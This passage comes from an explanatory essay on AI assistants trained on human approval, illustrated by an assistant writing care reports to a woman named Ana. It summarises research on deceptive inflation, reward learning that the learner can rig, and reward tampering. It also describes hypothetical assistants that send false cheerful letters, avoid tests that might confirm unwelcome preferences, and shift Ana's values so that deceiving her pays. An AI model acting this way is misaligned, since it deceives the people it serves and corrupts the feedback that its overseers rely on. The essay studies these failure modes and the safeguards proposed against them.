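Assistants can make this error without running deliberate experiments, because ordinary training can have the same effect. Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a learner that assumes people see everything ends up maximising how good things look to them. They compare the value a person would estimate from what she sees with the true value. The difference is the overestimation error when her estimate is too high and the underestimation error when it is too low. If Ana values outcomes and is 95 per cent confident in good letters, a week of neglect with a good letter has an overestimation error of 0.95, and a good week with a good letter has an underestimation error of 0.05.

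A learner can raise Ana's estimate by increasing the first kind of error or reducing the second. Lang and colleagues prove that if the state of the world fully determines what the person sees, any system that falls short of the best possible one because of this training will make its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), spend resources on making a good impression (overjustification), or do both.

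False letters are deceptive inflation. Overjustification can be entirely honest. Suppose the assistant could send Ana daily photographs that made her certain of her father's condition, but paying for them reduced the value of his care from 1 to 0.97. Her estimate would rise from 0.95 to 0.97, so the training would favour the photographs, although he would be worse off. (If she also values her own peace of mind, the photographs may be worth it, but a learner that sees only her approval can't tell.)

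Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened or have little time. Researchers have since run experiments to look for ways to reduce the problem.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests one of these on a language model whose training reward is flawed. During training, the researchers tell the model how strict its evaluator is, so it can learn to associate flattery with lenient evaluators. When people use the model, they tell it the evaluator is strict. The researchers measure how often the model wrongly agrees.

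| Training | Wrong agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original model | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| flawed reward, no correct labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| flawed reward, shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| flawed reward, correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Results with correct labels varied widely around the average. Six of nine training runs learned to respond strongly to the labels, but the other three kept the original model's tendency to agree. The standard deviation of the wrong-agreement rate was 15.8 percentage points. Wrong agreement rose again when the label described a more permissive evaluator.

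For Ana, this would mean telling the assistant to write every letter as if a strict inspector would check it. That seems useful, but someone must first label training examples by how reliable the evaluator was, and a person who relies entirely on the assistant's letters can't do that herself. An assistant trained this way might also do worse than before if it learned that its reader was lenient, as Ana is.

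The form of a report matters too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with something at stake if they were wrong. The AI was right half the time. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust rate of 50 per cent. False trust was much higher when explanations gave only reasons in favour of the answer than in the other conditions. It was lowest when explanations gave both merits and demerits, and the share of answers people accepted in that condition was also closest to the true 50 per cent.

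Ana's letters could include evidence against their conclusion, such as a missed meal in a week that was good overall. Her approval would then depend more closely on her father's condition. But her approval still wouldn't show whether she values his condition or her belief about it, because more accurate letters bring e and w closer together.

### Learning that the learner can steer

So far the assistant has made an honest mistake, but an assistant that chooses its own tests may also have a reason to prefer the mistaken ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent can do well by steering its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

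Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable.

The formal test for rigging is to average the conclusions the agent might reach, weighted by their probabilities, before it acts. If the process is unriggable, this average is the same whatever the agent does. Ana's choice between brighter reports and the nurse passes because, from even odds, it leads to 0.82 with probability 0.55 and 0.11 with probability 0.45, which again averages 0.5. The false letter fails because, with the figures above, the assistant can predict before sending it that its probability for the experience hypothesis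 will rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.86. A predictable shift like this is a reason either to update before gathering the evidence or to distrust the evidence.

An assistant rewarded according to its conclusions has reason to send the letter anyway. Suppose Ana really values outcomes and the assistant can predict the result of each test. As before, better care is worth 8 to her, and brighter reports are worth 10 or 0, depending on the hypothesis. The false-letter test is worth -1 to her under either hypothesis.

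| Test | Assistant's conclusion | Plan it then follows | Value by its conclusion | True value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offers her the nurse or brighter reports | outcome hypothesis | better care | 8 | 8 |
| sends a false letter | experience hypothesis | brighter reports | 9 | −1 |

The assistant prefers the false letter because it leads to an Ana who is easier to satisfy. Yet on both hypotheses, she would be even better off if the assistant skipped the test and just bought brighter reports. Armstrong and colleagues call such a choice sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent maximising its expected learned reward never makes such a choice if its learning process is unriggable, but that any riggable process can lead to one if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

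The paper also implements the example as a small grid. The agent could walk to money or a stethoscope, which ended the episode, or visit a parent first, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The experiment compared an ordinary agent, which obeyed the first parent it asked, with one whose goal was by definition whatever the mother would say. If the ordinary agent asked nobody, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right.

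- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother for an answer it already knew before collecting the money. It earned 9.5, while the other agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9.
- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and took the money. By its own reckoning this was worth 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The other agent earned 0.9.
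- When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the process was unriggable. The ordinary agent still asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45, since the father was sometimes wrong. The other agent earned 5.0.

The second result is the most worrying for Ana, because an assistant that suspects she values outcomes can keep its options open by never making her the offer that would confirm it. The third shows that an unriggable process isn't safe enough, because the agent can still choose a source for the wrong reasons. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent can only discover those facts.

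### Tests that change Ana or cannot be undone

A test can also change what it measures. Suppose Ana's a rises from 0.3 to 0.7 after a year of false but delightful letters, because reading them has become the best part of her week. If the assistant now makes her the most careful honest offer, it will correctly find an a of 0.7, but the assistant itself caused the increase.

The change affects what the assistant may do next. If neglecting her father would save her money worth 0.5, then neglect with a cheerful letter is worth 0.8 to her at her old a and 1.2 at her new one, compared with 1 for honest care. By changing her, the assistant has made deceiving her the better option by her own standards. An assistant that always serves her present reward function can therefore control what it learns by changing her. Recording her answers before any test that might affect her would reveal the change,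 but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should serve the old Ana or the new one.

People do change for good reasons, and any question may change someone a little. Ana might care more about her father after thinking about the nurse. But she can notice and consider how a question affects her, while a false letter works only if she doesn't notice how it is affecting her.

The harm to her father may also be permanent. On the outcome hypothesis, one week of neglect is a loss of 1 for Ana. A 2 per cent chance that it also leaves him half as well as before for the next 200 weeks would add an expected loss of 2. Most of the expected loss would then come from something that probably won't happen, so an assistant that tried the test a few times and saw no lasting damage could easily underestimate it. Since the assistant can still run an irreversible test later if it waits, it should start with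 tests that it can undo, such as making the letters plainer for a month with Ana's agreement.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to run such tests only on imagined situations, as ReQueST does. This spares Ana's father, but her answers may be biased in the ways that surveys about the experience machine suggest.

Another safeguard is to make the agent cautious. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen described an idealised agent that keeps the most plausible explanations of what it has observed and judges each plan by the explanation under which that plan turns out worst. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes developed a similar but practical agent called RAMBO, in which one neural network is trained to choose good actions while another is trained to make the least favourable predictions that still fit the data.

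A cautious assistant wouldn't run the secret test considered earlier, because it wouldn't lie to Ana if the lie might harm her at all. An assistant that looked only at averages would lie whenever the harm to her was below 2. But the cautious assistant would also keep buying care even if Ana valued only her experience, in which case brighter reports would be 2 better for her.

However, this protection lasts only while the assistant considers the outcome hypothesis plausible. An assistant that had misread three false letters would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.1 per cent and might drop it. Even a cautious assistant therefore needs a correct model of how Ana's approval depends on her beliefs.

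Some of the other proposals in Cohen's interview suit Ana less well. A myopic agent, for example, optimizes only for its next few rewards, so it has little incentive to run experiments or secure its signal for the future. But if its next reward is Ana's reaction to this week's letter, it has a strong incentive to make the letter false. Cohen would prefer people to build only systems that imitate humans, and a system that imitates an honest care manager would probably work well for Ana.

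A compromise called quantilization imitates people's better performances, for example those in the top 10 per cent by some measure. Suppose the measure is Ana's approval, and one care manager in a hundred would lie to her about a bad week and earn the highest approval by doing so. Imitating the top 10 per cent would then produce a lie one time in ten, and imitating the top 1 per cent would produce a lie every time.

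The last approach is to change the learning rule so that the assistant gains nothing by influencing what it learns. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always bypass their intended objectives by shortcutting the reward signal. Armstrong and colleagues count two of the designs from that paper as uninfluenceable and give a general method of their own. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. But if we tell it to maximise the reward that *would have been* written there had we never switched it on, it learns nothing about that reward by writing its own message.

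Ana's assistant could similarly try to serve the preferences she would have expressed if it had never sent her a misleading letter. It would then gain nothing by sending false letters, even if they changed her. But it would have to estimate what she would have said, and could be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a question, and Ana would have less power to correct them later.

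A more modest rule would leave her that power. The assistant could count a choice as evidence of whether Ana values experience or outcome only if she knew, when she made it, how the options differed in both. Her approval of a false letter would then not count as evidence. The rule doesn't protect her from an assistant that is mistaken about her father, because the assistant would take her false beliefs for true ones, so someone else still has to visit him now and then.
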